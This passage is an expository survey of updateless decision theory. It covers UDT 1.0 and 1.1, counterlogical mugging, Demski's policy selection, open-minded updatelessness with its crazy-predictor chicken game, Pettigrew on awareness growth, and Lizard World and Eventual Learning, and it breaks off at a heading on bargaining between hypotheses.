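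UDT doesn't always recommend paying. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega predicts the owner and sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending Omega $100. Once the letter has arrived, paying is perfect evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. UDT compares the two policies from before the letter:

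- paying costs 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average
- refusing costs 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 on average

The payment never removes any termites, so a UDT agent refuses.

### From single actions to whole policies

Wei Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out formally. When the agent observes X, it computes for each possible action Y

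EU(Y) = the sum, over possible histories E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and takes the action with the highest total. U(E) is the utility of the history E. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the agent's program returned Y on input X. The observation appears only in that supposition, and the agent never discards the histories in which it observes something else.

UDT 1.1 replaces the single action with a policy f:

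EU(f) = the sum, over possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the best policy once, before any input arrives, and afterwards only looks up what the policy prescribes. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and did not specify how it works. UDT therefore still needs a theory of what would follow if the agent's program gave an output that it does not actually give.

The difference between the versions shows up in Alice's card game, where she may show her card to Bob or hide it, and loses more the more he suspects that it is high. Her average losses are:

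| | Would hide a high card | Would show a high card |
|---|---|---|
| Would hide a low card | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| Would show a low card | 50 cents | 50 cents |

Suppose Alice uses UDT 1.0, draws a low card, and believes that she would have shown a high one. The entries for showing and hiding the low card are both 50 cents, so she gains nothing by hiding it. Likewise, she gains nothing by hiding a high card if she believes she would have shown a low one. She can therefore keep showing every card, which costs her twice as much as necessary. With UDT 1.1, she compares all four entries and hides both cards.

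Dai at first assumed that choosing the best action each time would produce the best policy, and introduced UDT 1.1 after finding an apparent counterexample. Appel compares UDT 1.0 to a team whose members all want the same thing but choose separately. They can get stuck on a combination of choices that no member can improve alone, even though they would all gain by changing together.

Once Alice has seen a low card, following the policy costs her 25 cents that she could save by showing the card. But Bob's guess depends on what she would do with each card, so she can protect herself when she draws a high card only if she is willing to pay when she draws a low one. They play only once, however, so an Alice with a low card pays to protect an Alice with a high card who doesn't exist. Someone who cares only about the actual outcome will not find this reasoning persuasive, and UDT contains no further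 argument about the card already drawn.

UDT 1.1 also requires an enormous amount of computation. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, an agent that acts five times has 31 situations to plan for and 2³¹ (about two billion) possible policies. An agent that acts ten times has 1,023 situations and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. Appel points out that no shortcut works in general, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every departure from it.

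### When the coin is a digit of π

So far the agent has been ignorant only of the coin or the card. In counterlogical mugging, the coin is a mathematical fact. *Doubts about Updatelessness* uses a distant binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. If p is the agent's probability that the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth

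2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is 50 cents when p is one half. An agent that had not yet calculated the digit would want to be one that pays. After calculating that it is 0, the agent can only lose a dollar.

A logically updateless agent would keep to the policy it preferred before calculating the digit. This requires a prior in which the digit is uncertain, which standard probability theory doesn't allow.

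Withholding theorems from the agent doesn't restore the uncertainty either. A universal inductor, a relative of the logical inductor, begins with no theorems and can take axioms as evidence later. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why it still learns the digits of π. The inductor assigns higher probability to simpler sequences. A short program generates the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description. So once the inductor has seen enough early digits, it predicts the distant ones.

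*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what such an agent does. If the agent is nearly certain that the digit is 1, a policy of paying looks worth about $2, so it adopts the policy. If it is nearly certain that the digit is 0, the policy looks worth about −$1, so it refuses to pay. It therefore collects $2 whenever the digit is 1 and never pays. Over many digits, it averages $1 per digit, twice what an agent that always pays would get.

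But this assumes that the agent Omega imagines still knows the real digit. If Omega supposes that the digit is 0, the imagined agent's calculation should presumably give 0. It would then refuse to pay, and the real agent would get nothing. Omega could try to find every place where the agent calculates π and change the result. An agent that used an obvious method would then refuse in the imagined case, while an agent that used a disguised method would still conclude that the digit is 1 and agree to pay. Omega would reward only the second agent, because the two did their arithmetic differently.

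The post concludes that the problem is unfair and that no clean counterlogical exists. To change one digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics. This objection is strong against an Omega that imagines false arithmetic, but weaker against the earlier problem with the mathematical bit b, where the predictor hasn't calculated b and considers what the agent would do for each value. No one has to imagine an impossible world there, and an agent that uses what it knows about b still does badly.

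### Why an early self cannot plan for its own thinking

Uncertainty about mathematics is hard to represent, but mathematics also poses another problem. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant points out that the usual models of UDT assume an agent that already knows all of logic. Such an agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be, so it can write a complete table of responses for its later selves to follow without thinking.

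An agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't write a table covering every theorem it might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program to run in the future. In doing so, it hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant therefore groups logical updatelessness with problems such as getting a powerful AI to keep serving people less capable than itself.

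Appel describes the same obstacle from the planner's side. To choose a policy, an agent must do long calculations of what each policy would be worth. The results affect its choice just as observations do, but it hasn't planned how to react to them. It could expand its plan to cover these results, but evaluating the larger plan would take further calculations, whose results it also wouldn't have planned for.

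### Letting an early state choose

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise in which the agent thinks for a short time, commits to a way of using its later thoughts, and then goes on thinking. On day n, it does the following:

1. Run a logical inductor only to an early stage f(n), which might be the logarithm of n.
2. Use the prices at that stage to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy on a list. Occasionally explore by picking a policy in a way the early stage can't predict. Otherwise, pick the one with the highest estimate.
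3. Run the inductor to stage n and give its prices to the chosen policy, which selects an action.

A policy here is a program that takes the later prices as input, so the agent can still use what it learns later. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, the tenth stage chooses one policy for every day from 1,024 to 2,047. The early market may not yet trade sentences about a particular day in that range, so it picks a policy that looks good for the range as a whole. The policy can look up the actual day when it runs.

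The list of policies has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most of the estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one whose market price was too high. With slow growth, a trader has time to find the top candidates and make money by betting against them all, which corrects the prices.

Policy selection solves the problem with the bit b, where LIDT did badly. If the agent gives b even odds at an early stage and expects the predictor to foresee its plan, it chooses the plan that is best on average. At the later stage, the agent knows b and carries out the plan. For the same reason, the agent learns to pay in counterlogical mugging, as long as the digit is too hard to calculate at the early stage.

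Policy selection also does well in Agent Simulates Predictor. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, even the weak predictor can repeat the calculation that picks it. The agent then sees, at that early stage, that a policy of always taking action 1 leads the predictor to expect action 1, and it gets about $1,000,000. ADT also gets this result, but only if someone gives it a suitable version of the world with a hole for the agent. Here the agent doesn't yet know what it will do when it chooses its policy, and this serves the same purpose as the hole.

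Another of Demski's cases concerns an agent whose creator wanted someone to plant flowers. The creator read the agent's code and would run it only after predicting that the agent would plant them. Planting is a nuisance, but the agent prefers it to never existing. An agent that already knows it exists has no reason to plant anything. An agent that uses policy selection plants the flowers if, at the early stage, it doesn't yet know whether the creator ran its code. The method may fail if the problem's description includes axioms from which the agent can infer at that stage that it exists.

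Policy selection also refuses to pay after the termite letter, and exploration leads it to take the ten in the five-and-ten problem. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski guessed that each player might cooperate slightly more often than it expects the other to, which would push both toward full cooperation. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player could gain by cooperating slightly less.

This approach fails on Troll Bridge if the troll punishes exploration, because the early stage eventually finds the same kind of Löbian proof that stops LIDT from crossing and then rejects every policy that crosses. A slower-growing f only delays the failure, since any f that keeps growing eventually reaches a stage that has found the proof.

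Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other trick then known. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also suggests that there is no single answer to the question raised by proof-searching agents of which counterfactuals are right. At an early stage, the agent doesn't yet know which policy it will adopt, so it can treat the world as a function of its policy and use ordinary conditional expectations. Each stage gives a different function, and none of them is the correct one, although some stages give more sensible counterfactuals than others.

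### When to stop thinking

The method depends on choosing f well, and Demski offers no rule for doing so. If the agent waits too long, it learns facts it should have ignored when choosing a policy. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are nearly useless, since logical induction guarantees almost nothing about its first stages.

An agent can lose money by choosing its policy from early beliefs. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 is 323, and says that it would have given $10,000 to an agent willing to pay if the answer had been 333. Paying looks worthwhile at any stage when the agent gives 333 a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1%. An agent that hasn't learned to multiply could easily give it that much, and if it chose its policy then, it would later hand over $100 because of an elementary mistake. Demski accepts this as a real trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay when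 the digit is easier to compute has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

In a later discussion of the post, Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which a very early state decides how a somewhat later state should choose the policy. Demski replied that it would be better to follow human intuitions about which facts to ignore. An AI might give up control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignored too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignored too little. Martín Soto argued that extra stages can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off, because they put a still more ignorant state in charge. To know exactly which facts to ignore, an agent must either have thought about them already or have a lucky prior. This seems right for a method that has to work everywhere, though a particular f could still suit the problems an agent is likely to meet.

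*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial guide, which depends on what the predictor holds fixed. Suppose one bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays its game on the second bit, with the same amounts of $2 and $1. The agent can look at the first bit before choosing a policy.

- If it doesn't look and always pays, it averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents.
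- If it looks and finds a 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it finds a 0, the policy is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −25 cents, so it refuses. This averages 62.5 cents.

Looking is better because Omega keeps the first bit the same when it considers a different second bit. If Omega also changed the first bit, the agent might do better to choose before looking. An agent should therefore choose its policy only after learning everything that will stay the same in the predictor's hypothetical. The post proves this for ordinary probabilities. The result doesn't quite carry over to logical inductors, and the agent would also have to know what the predictor holds fixed.

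### Other agents, and Dai's puzzles

By 2019, Demski no longer saw UDT as an ideal that only needed extending. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* considers UDT 2, in which policies are programs and the agent itself decides how long to think before choosing one. For this to work, the agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are, so that it doesn't choose too soon. Thinking longer is also a kind of updating, which UDT was meant to avoid.

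The larger problem is coordinating with other agents. In the game of chicken, a UDT agent can commit to going straight, and an opponent that works out its policy and responds sensibly will swerve. But two UDT agents may both make this commitment and crash. Each would like to settle its policy before the other does, which leaves it less time to think about a more complicated choice. Each also has to choose without being able to see the other's choice. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto counts such coordination failures among the main reasons against updatelessness.

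Demski suspects that agents can coordinate only if they learn about each other. Even FairBot, which cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will, can be seen as learning about its opponent. One can calculate what such programs do in rounds, where a sentence counts as provable in one round if it was true in every earlier round. FairBot then cooperates until the other player first defects, and never cooperates again, which is the strategy known in repeated games as Grim Trigger. Demski offers this comparison as an intuition, not a proof. In the discussion, Slepnev argued that no single strategy is best in games with several players, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. He still thought that UDT solved part of the problem.

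In 2023 Dai published a list of puzzles that UDT leaves open or creates. One concerns a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. The agents are paired at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal and 0 for cooperating alone. If 90% are UDT agents, they average 1.8 when they all cooperate and 1 when they all betray, so they cooperate. The CDT agents betray everyone and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the UDT agents do worse than the CDT agents even though they chose the best policy available to them.

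Another puzzle is about anthropic reasoning, or what someone should infer from existing as a particular observer. Under UDT, rival answers become different preferences about possible worlds, and Dai asks whether this is right and where such preferences would come from. Dai also notes that UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about whether their decisions are linked to other people's. Dai also lists the choice between logical conditionals and counterfactuals, on which Dai's M depends.

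### Climbing toward a good policy

In the *UDT1.01* series, Appel looks for a version of UDT that an agent with limited computing power could approximate. Appel thinks work on UDT stalled because people tried to handle every way an environment could respond to a policy, and that progress requires assumptions about the environment. UDT 1.1 needs a vast amount of information about those responses, and the usual presentation puts it into the prior without explaining how the agent got it.

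One such assumption is that changing what the agent does in one situation affects the chances of later observations by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of its policy. Under this assumption, about two million numbers describe the environment for the agent with two actions, two observations and ten steps. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces this to about two thousand by having the agent estimate how its actions affect expected utility, without working out every situation through which they affect it.

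The agent then improves its policy in small steps. Suppose it can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and the monster is prepared, and wins, with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 0.25, where it equals 0.5625. The agent asks whether fighting slightly more often than it expects to would help. If so, it simply fights, and if not, it takes the safe reward. When it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time it fights, and when it expects to fight more often it doesn't. If it predicts itself well, its probability of fighting settles near one quarter.

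An agent also has to decide when to let its later self choose. If exactly one of two actions pays $10 and the agent can't tell which, choosing now is worth $5 on average, and waiting until it can tell is worth $10. Appel argues that logical inductors come to prefer waiting, under certain assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the value of committing to an action now is no higher than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This fails if an opponent can see an early commitment but can't predict a later choice, or if the later self will predictably misjudge the action.

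UDT1.01 handles this by adding up several effects of an action and using the beliefs of a different self for each:

- For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on whether the present situation would arise, it uses the beliefs of the past self whose prospects were at stake. Someone stranded in a desert, for example, gets a ride only if the driver predicts that they will pay on reaching town.
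- For effects on situations that did not happen, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which way things would go.

A fourth term corrects for mistakes that the past self expected its later self to make. This agent would go back only to just before it learned the fact in question, whereas policy selection uses a single early stage for everything. It can also break an early commitment if the present stakes turn out to be much higher than its past self expected.

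Appel reports a proof that, under strong assumptions, adding a little UDT1.01 to an agent's plan in any one situation does at least as well as adding a little of any other algorithm. The existing plan can be any mixture of algorithms for responding to the agent's calculations in each situation. This does not show that the resulting policy is the best overall. Alice also can't improve her plan of showing both cards by changing what she does with only one of them. Appel accepts this limitation and hopes that agents with very many situations to plan for will rarely get badly stuck.

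The construction does not yet work with a logical inductor, so it still lacks a source for the beliefs it uses. Diffractor planned a series of ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the series page lists only the first five.

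## Open-minded updatelessness: revising the prior

An agent that chooses its policy early can compare policies only across the possibilities it has thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. Until then, the player had never thought of the rule, and so had given it no probability at all. Such a discovery is called awareness growth, which means thinking of a possibility that the prior left out, rather than learning which of the possibilities in the prior is true.

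Ordinary Bayesian updating can't give weight to a possibility the agent hadn't thought of. Suppose an agent has thought only of X and Y, and is certain that one of them is true. Evidence can shift probability between X and Y, but the probability of "X or Y" stays at 1. If the agent then thinks of a third possibility, Z, updating leaves its probability at zero, however strong the evidence for it. UDT doesn't help either, because the agent still follows the policy that looked best by a prior without Z.

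### The crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues work through a game of chicken between a driver and a predictor. The predictor moves first, and the driver sees its move before choosing her own. But the predictor foresees perfectly how she would respond to each move, and chooses the one that is best for itself. The driver gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

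If she would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, it swerves and she gets 0. An updateless driver therefore always dares.

Now add a second kind of predictor, the crazy one, which dares whatever she does. The driver doesn't know which kind she is facing:

| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 (it swerves) | −10 (they crash) |
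| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 (it dares) | −1 (it dares) |

If c is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. A "crazy" predictor may have dared by mistake or may want a crash, so it need not be irrational. Macé and colleagues think the more realistic cases involve bargaining, where the other side may have committed to a principle of fairness that the agent has never considered.

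So far this is ordinary UDT. The difficulty begins if the driver has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0, and then the predictor dares. Her prior gave this no chance of happening. Suppose it makes her realize that the predictor may be crazy. (She might instead have concluded that her eyes were deceiving her.)

A closed-minded driver ignores the discovery, keeps to her policy and crashes. Sometimes a closed-minded agent can't even do that, for instance if the rule it has just discovered forbids the move it had planned. An open-minded agent does the following whenever its awareness grows:

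1. It works out the prior that, by its present standards, it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.
2. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it follows the one that is best by that prior.

If the driver decides that she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probability, then under this revised prior always daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving has an expected value of −1, so she swerves.

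The driver is still updateless, as a different revised prior shows. Suppose she decides that she should have given the crazy predictor a probability of only 5%. Under that prior, always daring is worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares. But she has just watched the predictor dare, and a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. She can therefore tell that this one is crazy and that she is about to lose 10 instead of 1. She accepts the crash for the same reason that a UDT agent pays Omega.

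### Taking advantage of an open mind

A normal predictor that knows how the driver thinks can take advantage of her. If seeing it dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it can dare on purpose. She then gets −1, while a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Open-mindedness thus costs her 1 against a normal predictor and saves her 9 against a crazy one. By her revised prior, the gain is

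9c − (1 − c) = 10c − 1

which is positive exactly when c is above 1/10.

Macé and colleagues also define a more guarded rule, which keeps the old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent. In this game, a driver with the guarded rule always dares and crashes into every crazy predictor she meets. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer being best by the revised prior.

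One reader objected that this exploitation is no more acceptable than the ordinary kind, in which someone threatens you because they know you give in to threats. The reply was that a driver who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. Being open-minded therefore leaves her no worse off than being fully aware. This answers the complaint about the driver's own choice, but others still have a reason to act crazy to change her prior, which matters when agents race to commit first.

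Another reader suggested that the driver set aside some probability in advance for "something I haven't thought of". Macé and colleagues agreed that this could prevent some bad commitments. But once she has thought of crazy predictors specifically, she still has to decide whether to judge her policy by the old prior or a new one.

### How much probability a new possibility should get

The driver swerves if c is above 1/10 and dares if it is below, but the open-minded rule doesn't provide c. She could spread probability equally over the possibilities, but then c depends on how she divides them. With two kinds of predictor, c is 1/2 and she swerves. With ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, c is 1/11 and she dares. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set priors, but suggest that she might think about the processes, such as evolution, that could have shaped her opponent.

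The most popular general rule among philosophers is reverse Bayesianism, which requires the ratios between the old probabilities to stay the same when a new possibility comes up. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, rejects it, partly because of an example by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant in a flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to it being Bob, so "the singer is a tenant" also has probability 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. Reverse Bayesianism keeps "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" equally probable, so the second tenant gets probability zero, which is absurd.

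Mahtani's example is a counterexample to a version of the rule that covers all of the agent's basic sentences. Pettigrew gives a counterexample to a version that covers only the most specific, mutually exclusive possibilities. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and assign probability 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, and decide that you would have assigned 1/4 to each of the four positions if you had known. "Liberal" is now twice as probable as "conservative", although they used to be equally probable. Pettigrew considers this change reasonable.

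Pettigrew then takes six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and applies them to awareness growth. Some of them show that other ways of updating lead to worse bets, and others that they lead to less accurate beliefs. For new evidence, all six support the same rule, but for awareness growth they support three different ones:

- Anything Goes puts no limits on the new probabilities.
- The Weak Reflection Principle requires the present probabilities to be a weighted average of those the agent might later adopt. This rules out very little, because an agent can balance a bizarre response to one discovery with an equally bizarre response to another.
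- Conservatism requires the agent to keep its old probabilities for everything it had already considered.

The arguments that Pettigrew takes most seriously support Conservatism when the agent splits an old possibility into more specific ones, as with the two kinds of liberal. They support nothing stronger than Anything Goes when the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as with the crazy predictor.

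The old probabilities can't stay the same in such a case. Someone who gives 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan has that position. The bettor breaks even if Jan has one of these positions and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. Once the bettor has thought of leftists, they can see that the three bets together might lose money and can't make any. This is a reason to give leftists some probability, but it doesn't determine how much.

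According to Pettigrew, even Conservatism applies only while the agent still trusts its prior, and awareness growth often ends that trust. This tends to happen when people realize that they would have started with different probabilities if they had known of the new possibility. They may then adopt those probabilities as their prior and update on all their evidence. The open-minded rule revises the prior in the same way but doesn't then update it on the evidence.

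Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains how agents respond to awareness growth much less than how they respond to evidence. If so, there may be more than one prior that the driver "should have had". One reasonable driver could settle on 5% and crash, and another on 50% and swerve.

The rule is even harder to apply to mathematics. An agent may think of a mathematical sentence and find its proof at the same moment. The open-minded rule then requires the agent to use the probability it should have given the sentence before it had the proof, and there is no agreed way to set such probabilities. Macé and colleagues leave this problem aside.

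### Paying for the same coin every week

The driver's prior was too narrow, but Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an updateless agent also has reason to revise a very broad prior, because UDT may otherwise fail to learn. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page (summary last edited by Demski in May 2026) applies the term to any approach that allows some changes in the agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

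Demski begins with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin comes up tails, and the agent pays $100. A week later, Omega returns with the same offer about the same toss and says it will do so every week forever. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

By the prior, each weekly payment is worth $4,950, as in the original problem. (Demski assumes that the agent values every dollar equally, apart from a discount on later money that keeps the totals finite.) Skipping a week gives up $4,950, so a UDT agent never stops paying. After ten years it has paid $52,000 for the sake of a heads outcome that it knew from the first day had not happened. Demski expects many people who would gladly pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π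 instead of a coin.

Some readers were happy to keep paying. One pointed out that the case is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski came to think that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and that his other example, Lizard World, makes the point better.

### Lizard World

A decision problem usually specifies its probabilities, and people assume that the agent's prior matches them. But a realistic agent has to find out what problem it faces. It has learned a good deal about the world and has strong evidence that Omega is real and has tossed a fair coin. For a UDT agent, this evidence isn't enough, because its original prior must also contain nothing that outweighs the problem at hand.

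A UDT agent learns in the sense that its policy can depend on what it finds. In one reader's example, one of two envelopes holds $100, the other leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the envelope with the $100. Problems arise when the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would do in another.

Suppose the agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to living on Earth and 1/2 to living in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents that take their observations into account, and they give a reward R to any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. On Earth, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. By the prior:

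- paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475
- refusing is worth 0.5 × R

The agent therefore refuses whenever R is more than $4,950, even if it has lived on Earth for years without seeing a lizard, because it still chooses its policy using the prior it started with.

Lizard World doesn't have to be likely. If its prior probability is λ, the agent refuses when

R > $4,950 × (1 − λ) / λ

For λ = 1%, the lizards must offer more than $490,050, and for λ = one in a million, about $4.95 billion. If the agent can value anything only up to some limit, sufficiently improbable worlds can't matter. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

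The example of No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused Omega, had already shown that the choice in counterfactual mugging depends on the prior. Demski adds that no amount of experience can correct the prior's influence.

A reader asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since any Bayesian agent might start out believing that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat them. Demski agreed that this problem exists, but thought it was easier to deal with. An agent that updates can lower the probability of such a god as evidence comes in, and its designers can correct its expectations by giving it feedback. Neither helps with Lizard World, because UDT uses only the original probability. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't clearly help either, since a world whose inhabitants reward behavior elsewhere doesn't have to be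 complicated.

Another reader pointed out that the prior should also contain worlds that reward the opposite behavior, so the strange rewards might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he doesn't expect the rewards to cancel completely. He thinks that if nobody designed the prior with this problem in mind, then in many situations imaginary worlds will probably influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world.

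### Two definitions of learning

Demski defines two properties to make the problem precise. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and Pₙ be P₀ updated on everything the agent has observed up to step n.

- **Learning-UDT**: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning**: at each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f is a function that never decreases and grows without limit.

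They differ in the repeated mugging, where no agent can satisfy learning-UDT. Suppose the agent sees the coin at step 1, so that P₀ gives heads and tails equal probability and P₁ gives tails probability 1. The agent should always pay according to P₀ and never pay according to P₁, but learning-UDT requires its decisions to agree with both from some week on. If Omega stopped coming after 100 weeks, an agent could satisfy the definition, because the conflict would end. Learning-UDT therefore mostly constrains the prior. UDT with P₀ must eventually recommend the same actions as UDT with P₁, P₂ and so on, which is impossible if an outcome in one world depends forever on what the agent does in another.

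An agent can satisfy Eventual Learning with any prior, because Eventual Learning changes how the agent decides. Let f(t) be t/100, rounded down, with t counted in weeks. For the first 99 weeks, f(t) is 0 and the agent uses P₀, so it pays a total of $9,900. In week 100, f(t) becomes 1, and the agent now takes the coin's result into account, sees that paying gains it nothing, and stops paying for good.

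The same agent would keep paying if Omega tossed a new coin every week, since the latest toss is always too recent for P_f(t) to include. In the Lizard World example, the agent stops counting the lizards' reward once f(t) reaches the step at which it learned that it was on Earth.

The definition leaves the speed of f open. If f(t) = t, the agent takes every observation into account immediately and never pays Omega, yet it satisfies Eventual Learning. Demski intends a slower f, so that the agent can learn to pay when the coins are new. Policy selection leaves the same choice open for mathematical knowledge.

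Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that looks like a fault, and that UDT's success on problems such as counterfactual mugging depends on the agent having already learned which problem it faces. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning.

### Reasons in the prior and good reasons

Demski has an imaginary Bayesian raise the main objection, which is that UDT departs from what is best in the agent's own world only when the prior gives it a good reason to, and Eventual Learning requires the agent to eventually ignore that reason. Over ten years of the repeated mugging, always paying is worth 520 × $4,950 = $2,574,000 by the original prior, while stopping after 99 weeks is worth only $490,050. Before the toss, an agent that could rewrite itself would want to remove the rule that makes it stop. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing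 UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, also sees a tension between consistency and learning at the extremes, and counts UDT as one of them.

The alternative is to keep UDT and allow only priors in which such links between worlds don't last. The Bayesian answers that reality may contain lasting links, and that an agent whose prior rules them out is deluded. Demski concedes that a repeated mugging or a Lizard World is possible.

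Demski replies that a reason in the prior is not necessarily a good reason. If the prior describes the world well, the agent should follow UDT. Anyone who states a decision problem assumes that the prior does so, for example by stipulating that Omega's coin is fair. An agent that starts with a broad prior has no such guarantee, and much of what its prior contains is nonsense. Demski also answers the claim that any departure from UDT gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself, noting that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would not rewrite itself.

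The Bayesian objects that an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is its best description of reality. This objection is based on a mathematical result that an agent tends to rate its own beliefs highest when it judges possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions. Demski points out that the result covers only beliefs the agent can write down in full. A person can think that someone else's beliefs are more accurate than her own without knowing what they are, and she can expect her own future beliefs to be more accurate too. In principle, she could treat those beliefs as evidence and update on them once she learned what they were. But she would need a prior over all the beliefs the other person might have, which may be too much to hold in her head.

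Demski doesn't want to base his argument on limited computing power, because that would leave UDT as the ideal that real agents fall short of. Suppose we knew exactly what humans value and how to build an AI that follows UDT, and only had to choose its prior. A very broad prior would lead it to make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in. One with too much knowledge built in would stop it from making bargains we would approve of, such as paying Omega. The Bayesian proposes giving it our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. We might narrow it down to two candidates and leave the AI to find out which is right. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, we would want the AI to update, dropping the wrong one when it found out which that was.

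Demski thinks we are in the same position as this AI, since we are still working out which prior to use. The open-minded driver was in that position too when she asked what prior she should have had.

This requires a standard for calling one prior more correct than another, and accuracy alone isn't enough. Once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate probability for tails is 1, and an agent that used it would never pay Omega. Demski suggests that a coin counts as fair if its toss fits naturally into a long series that comes up heads about half the time and has no other pattern the agent could exploit. He doesn't have a similar test for priors as a whole.

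A critic of the post doubted that any kind of updating is safe. Someone could punish an agent for revising its view of which prior is correct, just as Omega can make an agent regret learning how a coin landed. On this view, an agent can choose case by case whether to update, but each time it gives up either the benefits of learning or those of commitment. Demski accepted this trade-off for any single decision, but replied that over a long series an agent can get part of both benefits by taking some of Omega's offers and refusing the rest. The critic's objection still applies to any rule meant to work in every possible world, though a rule could do well in the worlds an agent is likely to meet.

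### A rich prior that still allows learning

Demski leaves open whether classic UDT, unmodified, could learn if it had the right prior. The prior would have to be rich enough for the agent to discover what kind of decision problem it faces, including counterfactual muggings. It would also have to keep worlds like Lizard World from interfering forever, so that the agent satisfies Learning-UDT. If such a prior exists, the next step would be to show that the agent learns to act as well as possible in some broad class of problems. Demski credits Diffractor with some progress on this.

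Demski compares limiting the links between worlds to the assumption, common in learning theory, that the world contains no traps. He also suspects that an agent with finite resources might have this limit automatically. Omega's offer matters to an agent only if it believes that Omega's simulation matches what the agent would really do, and a finite agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time.

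One reviewer of the post would have the agent stay updateless about the physical world but learn about mathematics in the ordinary way. Taken literally, this would eventually stop the weekly payments for a digit of π but not those for a coin, and it would leave Lizard World in place. Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested instead that the hypotheses in the prior bargain over how much weight each gets. Demski asks whether this could keep a world like Lizard World from demanding too much.

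## Settling the prior by bargaining between hypotheses

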